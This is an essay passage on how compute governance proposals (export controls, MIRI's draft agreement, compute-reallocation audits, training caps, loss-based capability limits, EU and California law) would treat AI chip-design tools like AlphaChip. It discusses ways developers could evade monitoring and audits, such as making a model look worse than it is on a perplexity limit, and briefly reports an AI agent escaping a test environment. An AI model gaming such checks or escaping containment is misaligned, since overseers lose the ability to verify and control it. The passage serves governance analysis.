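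A lasting ban would have been expensive for the sellers, since Synopsys was earning about 16% of its revenue in China and Cadence about 12%. Software is also hard to keep from a determined buyer. In the month the ban was reversed, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling design tools to a Chinese military university on a US restricted list, and to pay more than $140 million.

Export controls are even less suited to AlphaChip. US export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, and Google doesn't need to export its private version to use it.

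To stop AlphaChip from contributing to general AI, a government would therefore have to stop Google from using it. By the earlier estimate, Google would lose a day or two of progress, and less if it bought Cadence's placer instead. Banning all placement software would have a larger effect, but it would also restrict companies that make chips for cars and medical equipment. Restricting a design tool would be easier to justify if a future program doubled the output of a whole fleet, especially if only one company had it.

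### Chip research and narrow AI in MIRI's proposal

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extinction risk, has drafted the most detailed proposal for limiting several links at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

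The coalition would restrict research as well as computing, because developers could otherwise make up for a limit on one by improving the other. The restrictions would cover research that advances towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Most of the argument for these restrictions concerns algorithms, but work on AI chips could also count as making verification harder. A chip that let a developer train a forbidden model in a small building would undermine inspections much as a better algorithm would.

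Such a restriction would probably be harder to enforce for chips than for algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to interview. Many more people design chips, and most of them work on ordinary products. The agreement's director could immediately extend the boundaries of restricted research if a delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

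Scher and colleagues want to preserve narrow AI. They name self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates for exemption from the agreement's training limits, and the director could add other activities that seem safe. Some exempt projects could exceed the training cap under supervision.

AlphaChip would hardly need an exemption. The San Diego group used 21,500 processor-hours for one circuit. If each processor did 10¹¹ operations per second, that comes to about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin. The run would stay below that threshold even if this estimate were a thousand times too low.

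If a larger design tool needed an exemption, the director would have to decide whether "safe" covers a program that is harmless in itself but adds to the computing power the rest of the agreement is meant to control.

### Tracking chips and restricting their use

Controls on finished chips are already in force, mainly between the United States and China. They began as limits on where sellers could ship chips, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also controls who uses the chips, by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

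Export controls affect who benefits from a better chip design, but they leave Google and OpenAI free to use all of the gain. Their effect also depends on which chips the government restricts. The H20 was good at inference and poor at training, but companies could still run inference on it and free their better chips for training.

Under MIRI's agreement, inference chips would count as AI chips too. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility within 120 days and update a register of their chips every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips and would have to treat broken ones as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Factories could keep making AI chips wherever this monitoring was possible,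 so a better chip design could still add to the world's computing power.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that governments could misuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. They say the political will for the agreement does not exist.

Chips that enforce limits themselves might need less inspection. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests building restrictions into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Because few companies make these chips, he expects that governments can enforce the limits through the existing supply chain.

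Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop such features if they had to withstand covert tampering by a capable state, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. They hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one to two years, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were. An owner who could hide a chip could also refuse to update its software.

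Rapid growth would help spread new security features. If every new chip had them, then at recent growth rates, chips with the features would make up 94% of the world's capacity after three years. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, since a developer needs only enough old chips for one dangerous run.

### Limits on moving compute to research

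A company could also limit how much of its computing power it uses to improve AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such a limit. The company would log all its computing, sort each job by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In a hypothetical example, a developer cuts the share used to improve AI from 66% to 20% and raises the share used for customers to 51%.

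A limit on the share of compute spent on improving AI applies at the point where displacement happens. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute may spend 20% on improving AI, and better chips add 10 units. Without the limit, it could give all 10 to research, raising research compute from 20 units to 30. With the limit, research compute rises only to 22. The limit prevents the developer from concentrating the gain on research, but research compute still grows with total compute, and only a limit on the amount of compute would stop that.

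Dean and Larsen also count customer inference as research if developers later use it for training. In their example, 2% of the company's compute goes to answering customers in ways that help improve its models. A company that served customers on inference chips and trained on the results would have to count that inference too.

The auditor has to convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and developers could exploit errors in the conversion. If the conversion overstated the value of inference chips by 25%, a developer that appeared to spend 20% of its compute on improving AI would actually be spending nearly 24%. Such an error could easily happen with chips like Jalapeño, whose performance varies with the model and the software. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but they argue that stricter auditing could keep the error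 to about 6%.

Limiting this path also requires deciding which activities count as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss a harmful one. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That makes sense for most research, but chip design can use little compute and still help supply a lot of it. An auditor who ignored every AlphaChip run could still see the compute it had helped supply, provided the company's records included the finished chips.

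Unlike a general shutdown, this proposal would allow companies to keep serving customers and doing safety research. Westover and Sheffield add that public access to models spreads both power and knowledge about what the models can do. The idea, from November 2026, is still a proposal, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.

### Caps on training

Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train AI systems and to run them. Scher and colleagues focus on training, and would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

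A better chip doesn't raise these caps, because they are set in calculations rather than in chips, money or electricity. Chip designers couldn't get around them by using number formats with fewer bits either, because Scher and colleagues would count the operations in the format used or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher.

But a better chip makes a forbidden run easier to carry out. The time a run takes is:

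time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, and calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends this calculation to larger clusters, assuming each H100 uses a kilowatt of power. The last column is for a hypothetical chip that does twice as much work per watt.

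| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could governments find it? | Power with H100s | Power with the better chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years | Probably not without a tip-off | 16 kW | 8 kW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | Unclear | 1 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | Probably | 10 MW | 5 MW |

The estimates of what governments could find are based on the judgment of Scher and colleagues. They think that 100,000 chips would be hard to hide and that governments could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster in the uncertain range could finish a banned run in under two weeks, even with H100s. Better chips would reduce the electricity, heat and floor space that might reveal the cluster.

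The limit on unmonitored clusters is set in H100-equivalents, so it would adjust to some improvements in chip design. If a new chip had twice the peak speed of an H100, an owner could keep only eight of them outside a declared facility. But the limit wouldn't adjust to improvements that leave peak speed unchanged. For example, faster memory might raise utilisation from 50% to 60%, which would cut the two-year run to 20 months. Scher and colleagues recognise that memory matters for training but consider operations per second more important.

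Money would not be much of an obstacle to breaking the cap. Chips that did 10% more work per dollar would cut the cost of a training run like Magic's largest, which used roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, from about $4 million to $3.6 million. A government or a large company could afford either, so the cap depends on inspectors controlling access to chips.

Better algorithms would weaken the cap faster than better chips would. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, Scher and colleagues would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. They therefore want to restrict algorithm research as well as training. If performance per chip also kept improving 1.6-fold a year, the number of new chips needed would fall 4.8-fold a year. At that rate, a one-time 10% gain in chip performance from a design tool would bring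 a dangerous training run within reach of a small hidden cluster about 22 days earlier.

Even under a perfectly enforced cap on training, developers could use better chips to run more experiments below the cap, or to run existing models faster and in greater numbers. Aguirre's cap on operation would limit the second use. Scher and colleagues largely leave it unrestricted, because controlling inference would require more intrusive measures. They warn that such controls become necessary once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself or automate much of AI development. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so developers may be close to that point.

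The agreement also allows AI chips to exist, so countries could abandon it quickly. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic alternative in which governments would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. Under the milder version, better chips would shorten the time needed, because a country that broke the agreement could do more in the days or weeks before others intervened. Scher and colleagues still chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI.

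### Limits on capability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can predict a new model's abilities with confidence. OpenAI has proposed something in between in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which treats limits on how far AI surpasses people as part of keeping people in control. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

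Their measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki had suggested it a week earlier as one that companies could share. He proposed that they wait at an agreed level until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A limit on how low a model's loss can go applies whether a developer improved its chips, its algorithms or its training text. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers this much better than a limit on compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. At OpenAI's rate of progress since February 2026, a 10% gain in compute would let it reach the limit about two weeks sooner, but not pass it if companies kept to the limit.

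Under a limit based on pretraining loss, the developer could still use the extra compute for reinforcement learning and longer inference, neither of which affects that loss. Chips such as Jalapeño make this a particular problem because they are best at inference. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, supports pacing AI development and published the company's own loss figures, but says that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica summarises two of his objections: developers would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

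Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under such a limit. It examines 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant pretraining loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If leading closed models behave similarly, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

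The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 35% to 75% of the usual speed. Ivanov also doubts that it would hold if companies could improve their models only after pretraining. They would then put more staff and computing into that work, so progress under a cap could be faster than the historical figure. Halving the pace would still give people more time to prepare than any of the chip gains described earlier would take away.

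Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. The second appears closer to the limit although it predicts the text no better. Measuring loss per byte would remove this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

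A company could also make a model look worse than it is. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, but could otherwise be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

No such limit is in force. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company can stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", which OpenAI gives as a reason for shared rules.

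### Whether existing rules cover a narrow tool

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both have rules specifically for general models, though neither caps how much compute a developer may use. The EU Act imposes duties on general-purpose AI models and stricter ones on models presumed to carry systemic risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is still not general-purpose if it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and law enforcement, but not chip design.

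SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers "frontier models" trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. AlphaChip meets neither description. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could start by disclosing in it how they divide their compute.

The table compares these rules with MIRI's proposal. Ricursive's Ripple-65B, at about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is a useful test case because it is a general model that is also used for chip design.

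| Rule | Compute threshold | What happens above it | Ripple-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus a test of what the model can generate | Duties such as documentation | Above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety reporting, with more duties for large developers | Below |
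| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on new runs | Above |

Ricursive would therefore have only basic duties under EU law if it offered Ripple in the EU, and some of those are lighter for openly released models. MIRI's agreement would forbid Ricursive from training a successor of the same size without an exemption, but would let Google keep training AlphaChip.

Legal compute thresholds can cover more companies as chips improve. If a 10²⁵-FLOP training run becomes cheaper, more developers can afford one and become subject to the stricter EU duties. Developers that meet those duties can still train their models with any amount of compute.

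Companies' safety frameworks come closer to addressing faster AI progress. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement as a danger to track, and Google DeepMind's framework from the same year covers models that could speed up or automate AI research. Both focus on the abilities of advanced general models. A chip-placement program would not trigger extra safeguards at OpenAI, even if its layouts went into every chip the company used, but an agent that could do the work of the company's engineers might do so before it designed any circuits.
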